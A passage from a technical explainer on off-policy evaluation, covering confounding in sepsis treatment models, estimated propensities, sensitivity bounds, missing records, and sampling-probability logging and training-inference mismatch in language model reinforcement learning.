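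The reply is more convincing about Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the system. Jeter and colleagues used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and built their own model with hourly steps. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their model recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues point out that a single case from a different model is weak evidence about theirs. They also say that the AI Clinician is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needs testing on new patients.

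These difficulties remain in work from 2025 and 2026. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes a study of whether the AI Clinician could be used in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a newer learning method on MIMIC-III, again without live patients. One of its measures is how often the policy agrees with doctors, so a policy that copied them exactly would score perfectly without saving any more patients than they do.

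End-of-life care is another confounder. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because their care no longer aimed at survival. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), a later study of a different policy, found that doctors gave vasopressors in only about 40% of the situations near death where the policy consistently recommended them. Vasopressor use fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The data did not show when families had decided to stop treatment, so the apparent undertreatment may partly reflect their wishes.

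*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a policy can score well by imitating such care. It reports some success in suppressing the problem, but calls evaluation the core barrier and clinical use "far from reality". The review *Medical world models* (2026) also concludes that policies learned from confounded records need testing on new patients. The original estimates therefore do not establish that the AI Clinician would save lives, and more elaborate weighting of the same records is unlikely to settle whether it would.

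### Errors in the treatment record

The calculations so far assume that the hospital recorded the treatments correctly. When Komorowski and colleagues prepared the test data, they found over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. Many hospitals had recorded prescriptions but not how fast the infusion pumps were running. The team excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units for having too few drug records, because a missing record could make a treated patient look untreated.

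Suppose 10% of treatments in the imaginary hospital are missing from the record. Then 360 severe patients who received treatment appear among the untreated, and only 30% of them die. This lowers the death rate of severe patients recorded as untreated from 50% to about 41%. Even with severity recorded, the estimated death rate if no one were treated falls from 23% to about 19%, which makes withholding treatment look safer than it is.

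The exclusion rule required an average of at least six drug records per day, one for each four-hour step. Jeter and colleagues object that all six could fall within the same hour, leaving the other steps empty.

Recorded times can also be wrong. MIMIC-III and the test database list laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, but doctors see them later, so a model of the doctors' choices uses information they didn't have. To test this, Komorowski and colleagues moved the slower laboratory results four hours later. The AI Clinician's estimated value changed from 84.5 to 85.1, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that a uniform delay in laboratory results has little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't test for treatments recorded at the wrong time. If a new step begins at noon, and a nurse starts a drug at 11:50 but records it at 12:10, the drug appears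 in the wrong step.

Long time steps can hide the order of events even when every recorded time is correct. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so, as Jeter and colleagues describe, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received the drug. This resembles the leaked choice in the MSN experiment, because the context contains an effect of the action. The model of doctors' choices then predicts that they give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, and a treatment policy may learn to do the same.

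Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour steps are "quite coarse" and call them a compromise with the available data. Shorter steps can reduce the effective sample size, because 72 hours contain 18 four-hour steps but 72 hourly ones. If weighting each step preserved 90% of the effective sample size, 15% would remain after 18 steps and 0.05% after 72. The loss could be smaller, since a policy might differ less from the doctors in any single hour. Nanayakkara and colleagues used hourly steps and reduced the number of possible treatments from 25 to nine so that the data would contain enough examples of each.

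### When estimated propensities beat true ones

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) shows that reconstructed propensities often give better estimates than the true ones.

For example, suppose the old assistant, which acts on risky requests with probability 0.1, happened to act on 1,050 of the 10,000 instead of the expected 1,000, and did harm 210 times. With the true propensity, each harmful record has a weight of 5 and the estimated harm rate is 1.05%. An analyst who counted the actions would estimate a propensity of 0.105, giving a weight of about 4.76 and an estimate of exactly 1%. The estimated propensity corrects for the excess of risky actions in this log.

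If the analyst estimates propensities by counting, IPS simplifies to

V̂(π) = Σₓ (n(x) / n) · Σₐ π(a | x) · r̄(x, a)

Here n(x) is the number of records with context x, and r̄(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in that context. The result no longer depends on how often the log happens to contain each action, as long as it contains each at least once. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* that estimating the propensities in effect turns IPS into a doubly robust estimator that uses these averages as its outcome model.

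Hanna and colleagues found that the benefit depends on fitting the propensities to the same log that the analyst then weights. In a small simulated grid, doing so reduced the error of ordinary, self-normalised and doubly robust estimators. Propensities fitted to separate records did worse than the true ones, because those records didn't share the log's chance imbalances. Fitting them to the log and the separate records together also did worse than fitting them to the log alone.

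The propensity model must also be able to represent the logging policy without overfitting. In tests on two simulated robots, using propensities from the neural network that best predicted unseen actions gave a lower average error than using the true propensities, though the difference was not significant for one robot. For the other, a smaller network gave an error about 25% lower still, so choosing the best predictor doesn't guarantee the best estimate.

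Zhou and colleagues prove that estimating propensities from more of the preceding history reduces the variance of IPS in large logs but increases its bias in small ones. It does not reduce the variance of a doubly robust estimator whose outcome model is already correct. In Li's benchmark, however, estimated propensities made IPS much worse because the logging rule was hard to reconstruct.

Hanna and colleagues' proof assumes that the model can represent the true logging policy. An unrecorded confounder violates this assumption. If doctors responded to severity and the record omits it, no model based on the recorded features can reproduce their choices. The average outcome r̄ then describes only the patients who received a treatment, not all patients with the same recorded features. In the imaginary hospital, the estimate for never treating anyone settles at 8.1%.

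True propensities would have solved the problem there. Suppose each doctor had recorded a 90% chance of leaving a mild patient untreated and a 10% chance for a severe one. Weighting the 270 deaths among mild patients by 1 / 0.9 and the 200 among severe patients by 1 / 0.1 gives 2,300 deaths, or the correct 23%, even if the record omits severity. This works because the policy of never treating anyone does not depend on severity. An operator who has logged propensities should therefore keep them, and can also re-estimate them and compare the results from the two sets. A difference too large to be chance suggests that the record is missing something or that one set of propensities is wrong.

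### A health coach with reconstructed propensities

Language model logs can also lack these probabilities. The health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* chose at each turn whether to use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyses health data, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The researchers reconstructed the probabilities of these choices from a pilot with seven students, who produced 350 turns and rated 280 of them.

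The researchers fitted one classifier to the choice of tool and another to the style of the answer, then multiplied the two probabilities. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. If the classifier gave a tool a probability of 0.2 when the true probability was 0.36, the record's weight would be 1.8 times its correct value. They capped weights at 50, but this affected at most 0.29% of them and would not correct an error of that size.

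Always using a tool had the highest estimated score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlapped. The estimates also suggested that always using a tool would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Only seven people were spread over four such groups, so this result may depend on one or two users.

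The researchers say the sample limits statistical conclusions and the narrow group of users limits how far the results generalise. They acknowledge that the reconstructed propensities can bias the estimates, do not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations, and leave tests on new users to future work. They still consider the method stable enough to guide further changes without new user trials, but a study with seven users and a calibration error of 0.157 cannot support that conclusion.

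Unlike hospitals, developers can also put a language model in the same situation again. If the coach has a 0.2 probability of choosing a particular tool in a logged conversation, running it 100 times on that conversation would estimate the probability to within about 8 percentage points. This requires the same model version, the exact prompt and the original sampling settings.

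## Giving a range when the record cannot be repaired

Sometimes the old system no longer exists, so nobody can rerun it to recover its propensities. An evaluator can then state how wrong the recorded propensities might be, and calculate the lowest and highest harm rates that this much error allows. A common way to state it is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. The model uses odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. It assumes that the true odds lie within a factor Γ (gamma) of the recorded odds:

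1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Γ

Here p is the recorded propensity and e is the true one, given everything that influenced the choice, including anything the log omits. If Γ is 1, the record is exactly right. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, convert this into limits on one divided by the true propensity:

1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ ≤ 1/e ≤ 1 + Γ · (1/p − 1)

In the assistant's faulty log, the recorded propensity of acting on a risky request is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. With a Γ of 3, the true odds lie between 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, which puts the true propensity between 10% and 50%. The new assistant would act half the time, so the weight lies between 1 and 5. Giving all 200 harmful records a weight of 1 produces a harm rate of 0.2%, and a weight of 5 produces 1.0%.

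| Γ | True propensity | Weight of a harmful record | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 18% to 33% | 2.75 to 1.5 | 0.3% to 0.55% |
| 2 | 14% to 40% | 3.5 to 1.25 | 0.25% to 0.7% |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | 5 to 1 | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| 10 | 3% to 77% | 15.5 to 0.65 | 0.13% to 3.1% |

The true rate of 1% is only just inside the range for a Γ of 3, because the true odds are exactly a third of the recorded ones. As Γ increases, the upper end rises much faster than the lower end falls. This is because a propensity can't exceed 1, so a harmful record always has a weight of at least 0.5, but the weight has no upper limit. A longer log reduces the sampling error at each end but doesn't bring the two ends closer together.

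The range is harder to find for self-normalised estimates, because changing a weight also changes the total that the estimate is divided by. Kallus and Zhou prove that a simple search finds the highest value. For each action, the analyst sorts the records by how much they would add to the estimate, gives those below some cut-off their lowest weight and those above it their highest, and tries every cut-off. With a yes-or-no harm, the best cut-off falls between the harmless records and the harmful ones. For the assistant, the range is 0.17% to 1.14%, slightly wider than the IPS range because the weights of routine records can now be wrong too.

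### Propensities that are right on average

Kallus and Zhou designed their method for unrecorded confounders, where p is the correct average but the true propensity varies with something missing from the log. The count of the assistant's actions showed that its 25% is wrong even as an average, but correcting it to 10% doesn't rule out a hidden factor. With a propensity of 10% and a Γ of 3, the weight lies between 2 and 14, and the harm rate between 0.4% and 2.8%.

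If p is right on average, the true propensities can't all be below p. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive a sharp range, the narrowest one that the data and the chosen Γ justify. Suppose a system really took an action 25% of the time, and half of those actions did harm. With a Γ of 3, giving every harmful record its highest weight implies that the action would do harm in up to 125% of cases, which is impossible. The sharp upper limit is 75%.

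The improvement disappears when harm is less common. Their formula implies that the simple and sharp ranges are the same if fewer than 1 / (1 + Γ) of the logged actions did harm, which is a quarter when Γ is 3. The assistant did harm in 20% of the risky requests it acted on, so its range of 0.4% to 2.8% is already sharp. Further work covers other kinds of action, including treatments that can take any value, such as a dose (*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, 2026).

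### Choosing Gamma

A range can miss the true rate if Γ is too small. In the log that omits whether requests were risky, every action has a recorded propensity of 82%, and the log passes the standard tests. A Γ of 3 gives a narrow range, 0.18% to 0.29%, that excludes the true rate of 1%. The range doesn't reach 1% until Γ is about 22.

One way to choose Γ is to leave out a factor that the log does contain and see how much the odds change. If the assistant's log did record risk, leaving it out would change the propensity to act on a risky request from 10% to 82%, which multiplies the odds by 41. An evaluator who thinks the log might be missing another factor of similar importance should consider values of Γ around 41.

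This kind of benchmark depends on which factors the evaluator tries. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) warns that researchers could pick comparisons that make the Γ needed to overturn their result look large. Leaving out one factor at a time may also understate the combined effect of several missing factors.

Operators may know enough about their own systems to narrow the range. If engineers know that a guard blocked at most 60% of the assistant's attempts to act, and did nothing else, the true propensity is between 10% and 25%, and the harm rate is between 0.4% and 1.0%. The propensity can't be above 25% because a guard that only blocks actions can't make them more frequent. Experiments can also help. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calibrates its limit for a job training study against bounds derived from the random assignment of eligibility.

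The evaluator can also report the value of Γ at which the conclusion changes, which Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. Suppose the new assistant may be released only if its harm rate is below 0.7%. With the faulty log, the upper end of the range reaches 0.7% when Γ is 2. The evaluator can then report that the assistant meets the limit as long as the true propensity of acting on risky requests was above about 14%. Engineers can check this specific claim, which is false in this example. The Γ value of 2 doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true.

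*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) combines the two approaches in data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring the heart. The procedure appeared to reduce survival at 30 days. But only nine of the 47 recorded factors had a benchmark below the Γ that would overturn this finding. An unrecorded factor no more influential than most of the recorded ones could therefore explain the apparent reduction, and the paper does not conclude that the procedure is harmful.

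An evaluator who can't defend any value of Γ can still calculate a worst case. Bounds of this kind assume only that outcomes have a minimum and a maximum, and Namkoong and colleagues trace them to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1990. The old assistant acted on 1,000 of the 10,000 risky requests and did harm 200 times. Nobody knows what would have happened on the other 9,000, so acting on all 10,000 could have done harm anywhere from 200 to 9,200 times. The new assistant would act on half of them, which gives a harm rate between 0.1% and 4.6%. This calculation doesn't use propensities, but the range is rarely narrow enough to support a decision.

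### Choosing a policy by its worst case

The same ranges can guide training. Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. If the baseline is among the candidates and Γ is large enough, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

Kallus and Zhou tested this on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had found 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease among women who took it, but a randomised trial stopped the treatment early because it was associated with more heart disease. Women who chose the therapy may have had healthier habits that nobody recorded. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, and they varied the bonus.

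With a moderate bonus, policies from ordinary IPS did worse than treating nobody, while those from the worst-case method did better for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, the worst-case method treated too few women and did worse than ordinary IPS. Leaving out recorded factors mostly changed the odds of treatment by no more than about 20%, though leaving out age changed them more. The paper therefore suggests protecting against a Γ of up to about 1.2, if no missing factor is as informative as age.

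Hess and colleagues compared their sharp method with Kallus and Zhou's on a trial of stroke treatments. They introduced confounding by removing 60% of untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure readings. Their method found the best treatment policy overall, with a Γ of 24, but they could identify 24 as the best value only because they had the trial's results. Kallus and Zhou's method quickly returned to its baseline as Γ grew. Hess and colleagues count this as a weakness, but a developer may want it if the baseline is a system with a known and acceptable harm rate.

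### Why the range explodes over many decisions

If the propensity is doubtful at every step of an agent's run, the limits on the weights multiply. With a Γ of 3, each of the three weights in the agent's faulty log could be anything from 1 to 5, so their product could be anything from 1 to 125. After ten such steps, the product could be anything from 1 to almost 10 million. Even with a Γ of 1.1, the highest possible product would be about four times the lowest after ten steps and 1.6 million times the lowest after 100.

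The actual bias can grow just as quickly. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which actions have no effect and a hidden coin flip determines whether the outcome is good. At each step, the logging policy is slightly more likely to choose the first of two actions if the outcome will be good. If it chooses that action 59% of the time when the outcome will be good and 41% of the time when it will be bad, then 97% of the runs that took it ten times in a row have good outcomes. Off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate that always taking the first action succeeds 97% of the time and always taking the second succeeds 3% of the time. Both policies actually succeed half the time, and more data wouldn't correct the estimates.

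Namkoong and colleagues solve this by assuming that hidden factors affected only one decision, at a known step. If only one of the agent's three propensities is in doubt and the other two actions keep their weights of 2, the total lies between 4 and 20. In sepsis treatment, the doubtful decision might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when doctors may respond to other illnesses missing from the record. Namkoong and colleagues assume that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

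Even then, multiplying every outcome by its most pessimistic weight gives a very wide range. Their method gives a narrower one by assuming a worst case only for patients who did not receive the treatment, since the outcomes of those who did are known. To find that worst case, they fit a regression that penalises predictions above the observed outcome Γ times as heavily as predictions below it. This pulls the predictions down towards the worst average that Γ allows.

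They tested both methods on simulated patients. In the sepsis simulation, giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them at first. In the autism simulation, starting with language therapy and adding a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who were slow to respond was better than using the device throughout. The table shows the largest Γ at which each method could still identify the better policy.

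| Simulation | Γ used to generate the data | Simple range | Narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics on arrival | 5 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| Autism, adding a speech device | 1 (no confounding) | 1.32 | 2.78 |

These values aren't directly comparable with those above. Namkoong and colleagues limit how far the odds can differ between two cases that look identical in the record, whereas the marginal sensitivity model compares the true odds with the recorded odds.

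The narrower method can be informative when its assumption holds, but the simulations that showed this were built to satisfy that assumption. The assumption would be plausible for an agent if, say, a person chose the first action for unrecorded reasons and the agent chose the rest, but it would fail if an unlogged guard checked every action. Namkoong and colleagues say that allowing even two to five affected decisions would require new methods. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates ranges for processes that continue indefinitely. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this method assumes the hidden factor's value at each step doesn't depend on its earlier values. An undiagnosed heart condition would violate this because it persists and affects every decision about the patient.

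### When records are missing altogether

Logs lose records when users delete conversations, patients leave hospital or servers fail to save data. It matters whether the loss depends on the outcome. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call a loss ignorable if it is unrelated to the missing outcome, given what was recorded beforehand, and nonignorable otherwise. They point out that the analyst can't tell from the surviving data which kind of loss occurred, and so has to know something about how records disappear.

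Suppose the assistant's log has correct propensities but a storage fault deletes half of the risky records, harmful or not. IPS on the remaining 95,000 records gives a harm rate of 0.53% instead of 1%. This loss is ignorable, and an operator who knows how many risky requests arrived can correct the estimate by counting each surviving risky record twice. If users instead delete half of the harmful conversations and nothing else, the estimate is about 0.5%. This loss depends on the harm itself, so doubling all the risky records would be wrong.

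Wang and colleagues study runs that stop early and never resume. Their basic estimator predicts future rewards from the patient's current condition and treatment. They prove that using only the surviving records gives the right answer in large samples if the loss is ignorable, but can give a biased answer otherwise. The correction is the same as for Criteo's subsampled advertisements, except that each record's probability of being kept is unknown and may depend on the outcome.

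Estimating that probability is difficult because the outcomes of the lost records are unknown. The method needs a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict the outcome but is unrelated to whether the record was lost once the outcome and the other recorded facts are known. For sepsis patients, Wang and colleagues used the previous score on a scale of consciousness. They argue that the current score influences when a patient leaves intensive care and that the previous score has no additional influence.

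In a simulation with 1,000 runs of up to ten steps, nonignorable loss biased the uncorrected estimate by −0.61, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. With 500 runs they contained it 90% of the time, so more data made the intervals less reliable. The correction reduced the bias to about −0.02 or less.

In real sepsis records from MIMIC-III, about 72% of patients had incomplete data for the first 48 hours, mostly because they left intensive care early. The correction hardly changed the results; the estimated value of the doctors' policy rose from 2.36 to 2.38, with a standard error of 0.34. Nobody knows the true value, so Wang and colleagues also took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them using a rule that was more likely to drop healthier patients. The estimate for the doctors' policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction brought it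 back to 0.99. This is encouraging, but they designed the deletion rule themselves, and the way data goes missing in real records might not fit their model.

Without a credible shadow variable, an evaluator can count every missing record as harmful. If m of n records are missing and no weight can exceed w_max, the IPS estimate from the complete log would have been between

(1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ and (1/n) (Σ wᵢrᵢ + m · w_max)

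where the sums cover the surviving records. Suppose 300 of the assistant's 100,000 records are missing and the others include all 200 known harms. With correct propensities, the largest weight is 5, so the harm rate is between 1.0% and 2.5%. The evaluator needs to know how many records are missing, for instance from a separate counter of requests.

As with Γ, the evaluator can report how bad the missing records would have to be to change the conclusion. If the limit were 1.2%, at least 40 of the 300 missing records, or 13%, would have to show harmful actions on risky requests. That is about 67 times the rate in the surviving log. Such a high rate is unlikely if the records were lost because a server failed at random, but quite possible if users deleted the conversations after something went wrong.

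When a harm is very rare, losing even a small share of the records makes the worst-case bound too loose to show how rare it is. Even if the log contained no harm and every weight were 1, the bound could show that the harm occurs less than once in 10,000 requests only if fewer than one record in 10,000 were missing.

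## Token probabilities and sampling settings in language model logs

A language model, unlike a doctor choosing a treatment, calculates a probability for every token it could produce next, so its operator could log exact propensities with little extra work. But the software changes these probabilities several times before it draws a token, and many logs contain a probability from before those changes.

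### From scores to a token

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σᵤ exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

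Top-k then keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way, the software discards the other tokens and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If S is the set of tokens it keeps and π_T(S) is their total probability, the propensity of a token in S is

μ(v) = π_T(v) / π_T(S)

and the propensity of any other token is zero.

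vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to its documentation, when a user requests log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities), the program by default calculates them directly from the model's scores. It then excludes forbidden words, penalises tokens that have already appeared, applies the temperature, applies top-k and top-p, and draws a token. The vLLM guide warns that the default values therefore do not reflect the probabilities used in sampling. A setting lets the user choose log-probabilities or scores, either "raw" (before these adjustments) or "processed" (after them). An operator who wants propensities needs the processed log-probabilities.

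vLLM's default has changed over time. According to a comment in the code, the previous generation returned values adjusted for penalties and temperature. An early release of the current generation returned only raw values, and its code listed an option to return adjusted values as still to be written. If an operator upgraded during a deployment, the same log field could mean different things before and after the upgrade.

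Even the processed values can be wrong for greedy decoding. The program always picks the highest-scoring token, so that token's propensity is 1, but it still returns the token's softmax probability, which may be 0.9, for the log.

### A case with two tokens

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a dangerous question with one of two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that leads to a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1, and the token that leads to a refusal has a probability of 0.9. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1, so the harmful token's probability becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012.

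An operator runs the model at temperature 0.5 on 100,000 such questions and gets about 1,220 harmful answers. An analyst wants to know the harm rate at temperature 1. With the true propensity, each harmful record has a weight of 0.1 / 0.0122, or 8.2, and IPS correctly gives 10%. But if the log stores the raw value of 0.1, the weight is 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, and IPS gives 1.2%, which underestimates the harm rate by a factor of 8.2.

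The opposite mistake overstates harm. If the run used temperature 1 but the temperature was recorded as 0.5, the analyst gives each of the 10,000 harmful answers a weight of 8.2 and estimates a harm rate of 82%.

With top-p set to 0.9, the refusal token alone reaches the limit, so the harmful token is never sampled and cannot be recovered by reweighting the logs. The table compares the three runs. For each run, the target is the same model at temperature 1 without top-p, which has a true harm rate of 10%.

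| Settings of the run | Harm rate in the log | Estimate from raw values | Estimate from true propensities | Average weight, true propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10% | 1 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 |

Using the true propensities lowers the average weight in the last row to 0.9, which reveals the problem but doesn't correct the estimate. With raw values, every weight in all three runs is exactly 1, so the average-weight test for this target always passes.

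Counting tokens reveals the fault. In the run at temperature 0.5, the raw values predict 10,000 harmful tokens, but the log contains only 1,220. For a full vocabulary, an evaluator can collect the positions where the most likely token had a stored probability of about 0.9 and check whether the run sampled it about 90% of the time. The program can also report each sampled token's rank. If millions of draws never include a token ranked below 20th, the run almost certainly used top-k.

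A log that records both raw and processed probabilities allows another check. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, at temperature 1, a token's raw probability divided by its processed probability equals the share of probability that top-k kept. This share can't exceed 1, so a larger ratio means the two numbers came from different calculations.

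### Repairing raw values

An analyst can convert raw values into propensities only if the log also contains the settings and enough of the other tokens' probabilities. The other probabilities are needed because the effect of temperature on a token depends on them. In the two-token case, a raw value of 0.1 becomes 0.012 at temperature 0.5, but if the model had spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, each would have 0.1 at every temperature. With top-k set to 20 and no penalties, the raw values of the 20 most likely tokens are sufficient, because the software discards all other tokens.

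*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) surveyed 105 technical reports and public recipes for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored responses. Fifty of them didn't disclose the sampling settings used to generate the responses. A request log can also lack settings that the server fills in. In one training framework, the program that requests text leaves out top-k, and the server appears to take it from a file supplied with the model. For the Qwen3 models, that file sets top-k to 20.

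Truncation (discarding unlikely tokens) removes a little probability at each position, and the loss compounds over a long response. Wang and colleagues found that a model with two billion parameters kept 99% of its probability on average with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95. If it kept exactly 99% at every position, only 0.99 to the power of 500, or 0.7%, of the untruncated model's 500-token responses would consist entirely of tokens that the truncated run could produce. The other 99.3% could not appear in the log.

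An operator can avoid the problem by switching truncation off, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does in its experiments. In a live service, users will then occasionally receive unlikely tokens that truncation would have removed. Comparing two truncated policies is easier, but the target policy may still keep tokens that the logging policy discarded.

### Two engines, two probabilities

Developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another. The inference engine, such as vLLM, is built to produce text quickly, and the training engine recalculates the probabilities of the same tokens to update the model. Even with identical weights, the two engines compute different probabilities, which researchers call training-inference mismatch.

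Rounding is one cause of the gap. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The engines add in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. Even a single engine can change its order when it handles a different number of requests at once. Some operators also run the inference engine at lower numerical precision to save time, which widens the gap.

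Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to tiny numerical differences because each layer sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference can change which experts a layer selects, and the calculations then diverge in every later layer.

The inference engine may also be running an older copy of the weights. Li and colleagues distinguish this lag from the numerical error and identify another cause of mismatch. If the log keeps only the text, splitting it into tokens again can give a different sequence from the one the model produced, so they recommend passing on the token IDs.

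Most of the differences are small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in log-probability was small for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence from a larger model, the engines disagreed about which token was most likely.

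*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measures the gap in log-odds, where odds are the probability of a token divided by the probability of all the others. Let p be the training engine's probability for a token, q the inference engine's, and ε the log-odds under p minus the log-odds under q. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

k = p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

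If the odds differ by a factor of three, k is 2 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. The same disagreement between engines therefore has a much larger effect on low-confidence tokens. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the average of exp(ε) was about 7, but the average of exp(ε)² was 9.2 million because a few tokens had very large gaps. A comparison model without experts had no such gaps.

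### What the mismatch does to training

To isolate the effect, the zero-mismatch study built an inference engine, VeXact, that matches the training engine's probabilities exactly. It uses the same model code and fixes the order of every addition, which makes it slower. The study then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. With vLLM, the reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a separate mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both kept improving, reaching 0.753 and 0.534.

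Many training methods use their own importance weight, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was generated. The trainer can recalculate the old probability or reuse the inference engine's. The team tried both on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recalculated probabilities, the reward dropped to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. With reused probabilities, it declined to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

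Recalculation fails because it gives the probabilities of an engine that didn't draw the tokens. Reusing the stored values corrects the denominator, but the trainer still improves the model as it behaves in the training engine, and some of that improvement is lost when the model returns to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the one the reward should have produced, while none did with VeXact.

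Truncation causes a related failure. If every response in a batch earns the same reward, the update should have no overall effect. But discarded tokens never appear in the batch, so rewarding every response makes those tokens even less likely, and penalising every response makes them more likely. Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with truncated sampling and counted overlong answers as failures. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50, as its choice of tokens became increasingly random.

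### Correcting the mismatch

One group of remedies multiplies each token's update by a modified version of k:

- Truncated importance sampling uses min(k, C), where C is a fixed cap.
- Masked importance sampling uses k if it lies between two fixed limits, and zero otherwise.
- Calibrated importance sampling uses min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)), where λ sets how strict the cap is.

The unmodified k would be unbiased for each choice of token, but its extreme values make the updates erratic. A fixed cap mostly affects low-confidence tokens, since they have the largest k for a given disagreement. The calibrated version limits the disagreement itself, with a cap that tightens as p approaches 1. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the calibrated version had the highest average score of the methods tested on three mixture-of-experts models. It needs a minimum value for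 1 − p, because otherwise the cap acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Removing the minimum lowered average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%.

Which correction works depends on why the sampler and trainer differ. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with two faulty samplers, one using 8-bit numbers and one using outdated weights. Besides truncated importance sampling, they tried score centering, which subtracts the average update that the sampler's tokens would cause if they all earned the same reward. The table gives accuracy on new puzzles, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the sampler matched the trainer.

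| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Numerical error stays roughly constant during training, so subtracting its average effect is enough to correct for it. Outdated weights fall further behind the current ones with every update, and the resulting errors affect the next update.

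Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source by running both engines in FP16, a number format more precise than the usual BF16, or by using kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on the number of requests. For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the inference engine selected and makes the training engine use the same ones.

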